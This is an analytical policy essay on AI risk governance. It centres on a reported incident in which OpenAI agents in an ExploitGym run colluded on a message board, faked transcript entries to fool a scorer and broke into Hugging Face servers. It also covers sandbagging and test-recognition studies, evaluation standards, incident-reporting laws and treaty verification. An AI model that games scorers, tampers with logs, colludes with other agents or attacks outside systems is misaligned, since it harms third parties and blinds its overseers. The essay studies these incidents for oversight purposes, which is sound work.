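The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around that check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up.

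The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly used up to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but produce information for the group. As part of this effort, some agents looked for a way into Hugging Face, expecting data from other ExploitGym runs to reveal how the scorer worked.

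On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own code on the company's servers and moving further in. About 700 agents took part, and over 90% of the 533 already established on the message board joined quickly. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the shared cheating project and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. The attack faded on 12 July, when many runs ended for reasons METR does not know, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

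METR concludes that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer, and that stealing the answers mattered less. The agents used another company's servers to try to get a passing score, not to hurt Hugging Face or free themselves from OpenAI. The episode was therefore less like a rebellion than some headlines suggested. But it also shows that agents can do real damage without any hostile aim, which makes the problem harder to screen for.

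The agents' attempts at concealment bear on loss of control because developers rely on transcripts to see what agents have done. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries. All the faking METR saw was small in scale, and whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But METR warns that more skilful faking would be harder to find, so it may have missed some.

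For several days, OpenAI did not control these agents in the panel's sense. It had authorised neither the message board nor the attack. People regained control, but more slowly than the dates of the attack suggest. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

METR openly states the limits of its account. OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from cases it flags. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that AI agents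 did much of the reading. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* highlights the investigators' admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers." The main events are well supported, since the messages record them and Hugging Face published its own timeline, but percentages that depend on AI classifiers are rougher.

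### Evidence from other incidents

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, two days before the Council met. The brief draws on METR's investigation, disclosures by both companies and wider research. Its summary calls the attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control. It stresses that no human directed the individual steps, and that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do.

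The panel offers two interpretations of the attack. The ordinary one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that the agents may then knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Better security would deal with much of the first problem but might only postpone the second, because a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

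According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has also documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents escaped from test environments, faked results or did things their users had not wanted. This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond one company or test. But the count cannot show how often such incidents happen, because nobody has published how many agent runs ended without trouble, and some misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

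On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to a headline in The News International, Australia had learned of it only months later. The access alone does not show whether this was misuse, with a user sending the agent to break in, or misalignment, with the agent going there on its own while doing something else. In either case a government could be a victim without knowing it, which is one reason both executives asked for incident reporting.

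Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's own systems had been involved in milder incidents of the same kind. He later told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record in preventing these risks, ABC News reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that agents from leading laboratories had hacked into outside websites and dealt with US government sites in unexpected ways. These short descriptions suggest that the problem is industry-wide but give little idea of how serious the other cases were.

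### Misuse: cyberattacks and biological weapons

The July attack is also relevant to misuse. No person directed it, but the agents got into a real company's servers. A criminal in charge of equally skilled agents could do the same to a target of their choice.

The attack does not show that anyone with a chatbot subscription could do the same. It involved hundreds of agents, the main model was one that OpenAI kept for internal use, and the agents began with working credentials they had found on the open internet. A criminal would also have to steal a comparable model or get past the safeguards that companies build into the models they release. The attack is evidence of what AI agents can do, but misuse also requires someone who has such agents and wants to do harm with them.

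The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and harder to interpret. Amodei made them his main example of misuse at the Council, but his September essay lists bioterrorism among the risks and argues mainly from the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve biology. Nobody can run a realistic test of whether AI helps people make a biological weapon, so researchers study harmless stand-ins.

One of the most careful studies is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In it, 153 people without laboratory experience attempted benign laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and the others with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many completed the core tasks, though the AI group did slightly better on most of them. The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025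 models could turn a beginner into a capable biologist. It does not settle the question for the much stronger models of late 2026, or for trained people who need help with only one difficult step.

The case for worrying about biology therefore depends less on evidence that AI has helped attackers than on how much harm an attack could do. People can usually repair the systems a cyberattack damages, whereas an engineered disease could spread on its own and kill people far from where it was released. A government could reasonably act on a lower probability of a biological attack than of cybercrime. Amodei's proposed ban fits that reasoning and would hinder legitimate researchers little.

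### Concentrated power

Altman described a crossroads to the Council. "One path leads to a world where power is concentrated, decisions are opaque," he said, according to ABC News, while on the other AI works for people. Open Magazine reports a related warning that more capable and autonomous AI could "concentrate power in too few hands" or take decisions beyond people's understanding and control. That warning covers two different failures, one in which a few people decide for everybody and one in which no person decides.

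Altman had already told the podcaster David Senra in August that he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people controlled AI and everyone else lost their voice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI is among the companies that would gain most from the argument for concentrating AI, but he added at the Council that people must refuse that argument even when it works in their favour, according to *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

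Clément Delangue went further, saying in Xinhua's report that the biggest risk was not simply powerful AI but the "asymmetry of powerful AI". He meant that attackers may have better AI than defenders, a few companies better AI than all the others, and a few countries better AI than the rest. In his view, a powerful model is much less dangerous when the people it might harm have one that is about as good. He proposed more open-source AI to spread capabilities and control more widely. His company, Hugging Face, is a platform for sharing models and would benefit from that. It had also just been on the weaker side of such an imbalance, when it had to defend itself against hundreds of agents that another company was running.

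Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies makes misuse easier to police, but it gives those companies the power that Altman and Delangue warned about. Anyone can run an open-weight model, including criminals, who can also remove its safeguards. Delangue argues that openness helps defenders too. Whether it helps them as much as attackers depends on the field. A company can repair its software within hours of learning about a weakness, so making good models widely available may help defence more than attack. No comparable repair exists for a person's immune system, so the case for openness is much weaker for models that could help to design a disease.

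METR's investigation shows the present imbalance. Outsiders learned what the agents had done because OpenAI gave three people access. OpenAI also set the period they could study and approved what they published, and METR could not run the main model involved. Delangue's proposal to require companies to share full agent traces, the complete records of what agents did, responds to this imbalance. It is much harder to find evidence that a company or government has already used frontier AI to impose its will on a whole society. Altman's warning about that is a forecast based more on general experience of unchecked power than on anything that happened in 2026.

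### From misbehaving agents to a risk to humanity

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". No incident so far comes close to that. The claim is an inference from present misbehaviour, and for loss of control it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, and break rules that they can state correctly. The July attack and the other incidents document this.
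2. Later models will be far more capable. The UN panel's preliminary report found that the length of tasks agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. At that pace, tasks become three to eight times longer in a year.
3. The misbehaviour will persist in those models, because developers will not have found a training method that reliably prevents it.
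4. People will fail to notice or stop it in time, because the agents will be faster, more numerous and better at hiding what they do.
5. The agents will then cause harm that humanity cannot recover from.

The growth in capability is well established, but it is less certain whether misbehaviour will persist. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix it, since customers do not want agents that break into other people's computers. However, developers can most easily fix behaviour they can see, and training an agent to avoid visible cheating could also teach it to cheat in less visible ways.

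The July attack offers evidence for both sides on whether people would react in time. It went on for days, but the agents were clumsy. METR describes them crashing their own runs, duplicating work and getting into conflicts, and they never found the general way to fool the scorer that they were looking for. A more capable group might make fewer of these mistakes, but defenders would also have better AI and would have learned from the July attack.

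The last step, to a threat to humanity as a whole, has the least evidence. The botnet in Amodei's essay would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but economies have survived disasters of that kind before. He writes only that the damage would continue to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. To threaten humanity as a whole, AI systems would need some way to kill very large numbers of people or to hold on to power that nobody could take back. The July attack does not show agents seeking either. Altman stressed another route, in which AI increasingly builds its own successors. According to IT之家, he warned that progress could then become too fast for people to follow or to intervene when they need to. That would make it harder to react in time, but it does not explain how the final harm would happen.

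An unlikely chain of events can still deserve attention. If, for illustration, each of the last three steps has a one-in-ten chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Altman told the Council that this level of risk, 0.1%, was still unacceptable. If each step instead has a one-in-two chance, the total rises to 12.5%. The evidence does little to settle which guess is closer, since nobody has measured these chances and the UN panel declined to estimate them.

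Bengio puts the burden of proof on the developers. When the panel released its preliminary report, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase, according to GDN Online. That is true, and it is a good reason to be cautious in building systems that nobody can yet show to be safe. But it does not make catastrophe probable, since many things turn out well without a scientific guarantee of safety.

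### Disputes over which dangers get attention

According to Xinhua, Delangue warned the meeting that science-fiction imagery and descriptions of AI as if it were human could increase public fear, and argued that such narratives should not drive decisions. His objection carries some weight because he heads the company that the agents attacked. It also applies to Amodei's essay, which compares the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group.

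In July, programs exchanged messages through a channel their operator had not approved and then broke into another company's servers, and this remains true when described without human-like language. The wording matters more for predicting what agents will do. "Fanatically devoted" suggests a stable character that would appear again elsewhere, perhaps in worse ways, whereas a tendency to cooperate on cheating in one badly designed test might not carry over. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so Delangue is right to ask for restraint on this point.

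A related complaint is that talk of misaligned agents excuses companies. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability, a remedy that already exists. They have a point about responsibility, since OpenAI chose to run the test, built the environment and failed to keep the agents apart, and an agent's misalignment does not excuse any of that. But the two explanations are compatible. The panel said in its press release that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the environment is one of Bengio's three conditions. Liability would give companies a reason to contain their agents better, but they would still need to work out how to train agents that do not try to get out.

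Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while safety risks that exist today get less priority. She pointed to military AI systems, which "are already used to kill people". The Hürriyet Daily News article that quotes her also lists mass surveillance, the environmental impact of data centres and uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects that the companies' warnings draw attention away from.

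Hacking incidents are an odd item on that list, since they are the main evidence for the danger that Altman and Amodei described. The UN had not forgotten about weapons either. Guterres put them first in the Council's 2025 debate and warned again of "killer robots" the day before the 2026 meeting. Borenstein and Peltz report that experts and European leaders considered such weapons already real or dangerously close.

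Shoker's objection is strongest on military targeting, which the three dangers don't cover. When an army uses AI to find and kill people as its commanders intend, the system is under control, the use is official policy, and many countries may have the same technology. A government could do everything Altman and Amodei asked for without restricting this use. They ran companies that sell AI and spoke about the risks of their own products, so they naturally began with accidents and criminals. The Council's members had less reason to accept that choice of dangers, because the Council exists to deal with war.

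## Common safety tests and incident reports

Altman and Amodei both asked governments for common tests of frontier AI and a way to report incidents. Testers try to find a dangerous ability before it does harm, and incident reports let other people protect themselves after something has gone wrong. The details of the tests and the reporting system determine whether a model counts as dangerous and whether the victim of an attack hears about it.

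### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially what could be dangerous. Testers start with a threat, such as a criminal gang that wants to break into a hospital's network, and ask which parts of the job the gang cannot do alone. If the gang can't turn a known software weakness into a working attack, the evaluation should measure how well the model can do it.

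Next, testers need tasks that stand in for the skill. In ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running in July, the agent has to retrieve a hidden flag, so a computer can score thousands of attempts. Biology has no such convenient test, so testers use exam questions or harmless laboratory work and then have to guess how well the results predict the skill itself.

The testers also decide how much help to give the model. A determined attacker would give it tools, time and many attempts, and would try to remove its safeguards, so testers who want to know the worst case do the same. The number of attempts alone can change the result. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task will probably fail if it gets only one, but with 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One success may be enough for an attacker if the failed attempts go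 undetected.

Before the test, the company should set a threshold and decide what it will do if the model crosses it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined a "High" level, at which a model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" level, at which it could create new ones. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. Test scores alone do not show which level a model has reached, so experts weigh the results and managers decide.

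When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually adds protections and seldom cancels the release. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with stricter security and stronger filters than earlier Claude models had.

### Why two laboratories get different answers

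Some tasks in the July run of ExploitGym were impossible, and faults like this can easily lead laboratories to report different scores for the same model. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 10 of them impossible, and a model solves 45 without cheating. A laboratory that drops the impossible tasks would report 50%, while one that misses them would report 45%.

Cheating can make a much larger difference. The July agents could produce the correct flag for any task, so a laboratory that checked only the flag could give the same model 100%, while one that read the transcripts would still give it 45% or 50%. The shared message board would also distort the scores, because they would partly measure what a group of agents could do.

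Laboratories also build different software around a model. In August 2025 the security company XBOW reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had roughly doubled the performance of its hacking agent, although OpenAI's own tests had found only modest hacking ability in the model. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it had a reason to publicise the result. Both findings can still be correct, because XBOW built its software specifically for hacking.

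A common standard would therefore have to specify how tests are run and scored, as well as the tasks themselves. Laboratories would need to agree on the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards are on, which tools it gets, how much computing power and how many attempts it may use, whether agents can communicate, what counts as success, and how to handle faulty tasks.

Standardizing all this makes scores comparable, but it can also make them too low, because attackers can exceed the agreed budget. Laboratories could report scores at several budgets, so that readers can see whether more effort keeps producing more success. Deciding whether to keep the tasks secret is harder. Developers may train on public tasks, even by accident, which would make the model look better than it is, but outsiders cannot check the quality of secret ones. Someone whom both developers and governments trust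 has to keep the secret tasks, and a rival country may not trust the same people.

### The limits of testing

An evaluation can establish only a minimum for what a model can do, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. If it fails all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Somebody may also find a better way to use the model months after the test.

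Models that recognise a test make the problem worse. The July agents planned their cheating around the scorer they expected. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stated that it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated check of its behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will be too reassuring. A model may also hide what it can do. In experiments that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. The researchers had given the model that incentive, so the experiment shows that models can do this but provides little evidence of how often they do.

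Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by making it more realistic. But an agent with access to real systems can damage them, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. A standard for evaluations would have to cover how laboratories contain the models they test.

ExploitGym also did not measure the danger that emerged in July, when agents chose to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task. It tests only whether agents can exploit software. Amodei asked for common tests of loss of control as well as misuse. Tests for loss of control are much harder to write because testers have to predict what a model will do in circumstances they have not thought of.

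### What counts as an incident

Tests will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear about the failures that follow. California and the European Union already require companies to report some of these failures.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report these "critical safety incidents":

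- access to a model's parameters, or theft or alteration of them, without permission, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it materially raises catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

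The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice include frontier models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code sets reporting deadlines in days. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025.

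The four briefers at the Council wanted something broader, though Xinhua's account of their requests contains few details on timing or secrecy. The table compares their requests with the two laws.

| | What counts | Who hears | How fast | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death, injury, catastrophic damage or dangerous deception | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Reports are exempt from public-records requests |
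| EU | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Altman | Incidents sorted by an agreed classification | Governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, at least for threats | "Rapid" | Threat information travels through secure channels |
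| Amodei | Incidents significant to global security | Governments | No deadline | No rule |
| Bengio | Whatever a common definition covers | Users of a shared reporting mechanism | No deadline | No rule |
| Delangue | AI incidents, with full agent traces | The "global community" | No deadline | As little as possible |

Most of the legal triggers apply only after serious harm has happened. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, because the same fault may kill people the next time. The common definition Bengio requests would determine whether near misses count as incidents.

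Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Australian case that became public on the day of the Council meeting, and neither would have required it to tell Australia. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The incident therefore involved no outside user and no injuries. The prime minister disclosed it about three months after it happened.

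Delangue's proposal would give outsiders much better evidence than a company's summary. METR could reconstruct the July attack because it had such records, including the agents' written reasoning. But the traces of a successful attack can also contain working passwords, personal data and instructions for repeating the attack, and competitors could train their own models on the reasoning in them. Few people could read through them without help from AI agents, as METR's investigators found. It would be safer to give the victim and approved investigators the full traces quickly, and to publish an edited version once the people affected had fixed the vulnerabilities. Delangue has good reason to oppose letting the developer do the editing, because his company, as the victim, had to work out what had happened.

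### The US–China channel

Two days after the Council meeting, Trump and Xi agreed on a separate arrangement between the United States and China during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", together with a dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet by November. SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two commitments. The two governments used different names for AI, although the White House said they had agreed to call it super intelligence, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

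The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September. The next day, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This proposal did not result from the speeches at the Council.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary did not mention testing. A week later, EconoTimes found no public document specifying who would staff the alert channel, which incidents qualified or what either side should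 do after an alert.

Such lines have a poor record. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. A call on the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, but the July attack lasted only about three days. The people who staff these lines also lack the expertise to interpret an AI incident.

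In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings on a narrow subject, modelled on the U.S. and Chinese militaries' talks on safety at sea. Officials who already know each other and share a definition of an incident would be more likely to answer each other's calls, though regular meetings would not remove the political reasons for refusing.

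By early December neither government had publicly reported using the channel, though they could have used it without announcing it. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue.

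### How a scheme would have handled the Hugging Face attack

The July attack is a borderline case under California's law. It killed and injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so it would count as a reportable incident only if the agents deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Whether they did is arguable either way. Some agents faked entries in their own transcripts, which ExploitGym was not designed to provoke, but they said they did it to fool the automated scorer and did not mention people. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better, but the Act's definition of serious harm still applies, and it is debatable how far the duty covers a model that a company uses only internally.

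Under a scheme built from the briefers' requests, OpenAI should have told Hugging Face first, within hours of noticing the attack, which credentials the agents had used and which servers they had reached. Telling a victim this carries almost no risk of spreading the danger, because the victim can use the information to shut the attackers out. Neither AI law requires such a warning, although OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, was arguing for such a duty by September.

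The government's cybersecurity agency should have heard about the incident within a day, so that it could look for other victims. Other AI developers needed to know within a few days that OpenAI's agents had turned an internal software store into a message board, and that agents elsewhere might do the same. That warning would carry some risk, since a later model could learn the trick if its training data included the description. A secure channel of the kind Altman requested would reduce the risk. The public should have heard soon after Hugging Face revoked the credentials.

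The channel between Washington and Beijing would have had no role because the victim was an American company, but it would matter if such agents got into a Chinese ministry. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. A call within hours might prevent that mistake, if the Chinese side believed it.

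All these deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so companies that don't look for incidents get more time to report them. OpenAI has said its agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, two months before the attack. A reporting rule also needs to require companies to monitor their agents and keep records of what they do.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

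In the second case, which involved no attack, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing models it had not yet released when its researchers discovered, independently of the other company, that some cryptographic methods in use online are weaker than experts had thought. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics and not in anyone's software. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

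The public had received its first warning three days earlier, on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the cryptography that guards sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a way to decrypt them. This threatens state secrets that must stay secret for decades much more than it threatens online shopping.

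Neither company named an algorithm, and both are withholding their methods. They advised moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of standards based on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse.

Neither the California law nor the EU Act would have required this report, because the models had done what the testers asked and nothing had gone wrong. The channel Bessent described for serious incidents involving a country's own models does not obviously cover it either. A notification scheme limited to incidents would therefore miss one of the most consequential findings a test can produce. Altman's request for secure channels to share new vulnerabilities comes closest to covering such findings.

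Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to the maker, allow a fixed time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publish. That practice does not work well here because the flaw is in the mathematics and a patch cannot fix it. Every bank, hospital and ministry that uses an affected method has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones earlier. Organisations with less money and expertise will need longer, and publishing the details before they finish would give attackers the advantage.

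So it was right to tell a government first and the public in general terms later. The choice of government is more awkward, because the NSA not only protects American secrets but also intercepts other countries' communications, and a weakness that only it and two companies understand is valuable for that work. The Rupture Brief describes such knowledge as becoming the private holding of two AI labs and the officials they consult. Altman had warned the Council in September about powerful AI in too few hands, and his own company had to decide whom to trust with the results. The companies could reduce the problem by telling a body with a purely defensive job, such as the federal standards agency NIST, at the same time as the NSA.

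Allied governments should be told next, followed by the engineers who maintain widely used encryption software. Each additional person who knows the details makes a leak more likely, so the engineers should learn only which methods to replace first. Everyone else has to guess which methods are affected. For example, it is not clear from the statement whether they include the common type of cryptography that Bitcoin depends on. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% after the announcement and fell back the same afternoon.

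China presents the hardest choice. Its hospitals and banks may use the same mathematics, but details of the weaknesses would also help its intelligence services. A general warning would protect ordinary Chinese users almost as well, since the replacement standards are public. The details may not stay secret anyway. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." A Chinese laboratory could make the same discovery and tell only its own government. The United States and China could agree in advance to warn each other when a method is unsafe, without explaining how to break it.

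The companies will not publish exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them to the government. They could give the dates to a regulator in confidence without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

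## Narrow bans and how countries could verify them

States have had a treaty against biological weapons for half a century, but it gives them no way to check on each other. Amodei has proposed also banning the use of AI to develop such weapons. The value of a new ban depends on what it would add to the treaty and on verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

### What a ban would add to the Biological Weapons Convention

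The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has nearly 190 members. It bans them from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins of types or in amounts that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Members also may not help anyone else make such weapons, and they must stop people on their territory from making them. The ban covers every method of production, so a member that used AI to develop a biological weapon would already be breaking it.

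The Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. In the 1990s governments worked on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose government and company secrets. Both objections come up again with AI. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention using an AI verification system, so his government seems to accept that the Convention needs better verification.

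States have already promised not to make these weapons, so a ban that only repeated the promise and mentioned AI would change little. Stanciuc reports that Amodei's example of misuse was bioterrorists, and the Convention is weak against them. Its drafters did not have to consider a company whose product might help a terrorist on another continent. A new agreement could require every government to make AI developers test their models for the ability to help bioterrorists and keep safeguards on any model that has it.

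Reports of the speech don't include any wording for the ban. A hypothetical draft might say that no state may use AI to develop biological weapons or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Vaccine researchers would need an exception, because they study how diseases infect people and escape the immune system, and a weapon-maker would want some of the same knowledge. The Convention distinguishes peaceful work from weapons work partly by quantity, since small samples are easier to justify than tonnes. Advice from a model can't be measured that way, so the distinction would depend on the user's purpose, which a developer can rarely be sure of from a conversation. A ban on all AI work on altering organisms would avoid this problem but rule out too much useful research. For example, on the day of the meeting Anthropic announced that Claude had found what might be a new gene-editing mechanism,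 and Xinhua reports that Amodei told the Council it could be useful in gene therapy.

Open-weight models cause a different problem. A company might publish a model with good safeguards, a stranger in another country might retrain it to remove them, and somebody else might use the altered version to work on a weapon. The user would have broken the invented rule, but the company would not, because it neither used the model for this purpose nor developed a weapon, and its government would not have knowingly allowed anything. A stricter treaty could make governments answerable for foreseeable alterations. Developers would then have to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, because, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody can recall or patch an open-weight model after release. That rule would most affect Chinese developers, who publish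 the best open-weight models. An agreement that sounds easy to support could therefore become contentious once lawyers start to define its terms.

A state's defensive laboratory is the hardest case. The Convention permits protective research, so military scientists may study dangerous agents to develop detectors, drugs and vaccines. They might also ask a model what an enemy could do, and the answer would be useful for both defence and attack. Other states would have to trust what the laboratory said about its intentions. Members of the Convention already exchange annual declarations about their defence programmes, though many don't submit one, and a new agreement could add the use of AI to those declarations. Other states would then know where to ask questions, but the declarations wouldn't expose a laboratory that lied.

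Governments can also act later, when somebody tries to turn a design into a physical thing. In June 2026 Altman and Amodei signed a letter on screening DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA check who is ordering and compare the order with lists of dangerous sequences. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from Claude, an altered open-weight model or a textbook, and an auditor can check a DNA company without seeing anyone's AI model. Suppliers everywhere need to take part, but of the measures discussed here, screening requires the least from rival governments. It would be useful even if negotiations over an AI ban failed.

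### Why the chance of detection matters

An example with invented numbers shows what verification has to achieve. Two states agree to restrain their AI development. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A state that cheats undetected gets 4, because it pulls ahead while the other waits. If the other state detects the cheating, both go back to racing and the cheater gets 1.

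Let p be the chance of detection. A cheat can expect

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p.

A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, so cheating is worthwhile only if 4 − 3p is greater than 3, which means p, the chance of being caught, is below one third. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter them. They can also combine weak methods. Two independent methods that each have a 20% chance of catching a cheat have a 36% chance together (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), which is just enough to deter cheating.

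The threshold depends heavily on how much a government thinks it could gain by cheating. If leaders believe that the first country to build a much stronger AI will dominate the rest, they might value undetected cheating at 10 instead of 4, and detection would have to be at least 78% likely. If undetected cheating is worth less than 3, no government wants to cheat and the agreement needs no inspectors. The United States and China are probably close to that position on keeping biological weapons from terrorists, but the Soviet case shows that governments may still want to cheat when an agreement covers their own weapons programmes.

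The example gives no payoff for the honest state while the other is cheating, though fear of that position may be what keeps a government from signing. It assumes that cheating is detected immediately, but a state caught after two years may keep its lead. It also ignores the risk that inspectors can mistakenly accuse an honest state and restart the race for no reason. Finally, it assumes that racing is merely wasteful. If a race could end in loss of control over AI, the cheating state would suffer too, and a government that believed this would have less reason to cheat.

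### What the proposed methods can detect

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about large-scale computing, because computing needs chips and inspectors can count chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It examines how to check whether the declared work on those chips is what its owner claims, and whether anyone is doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre.

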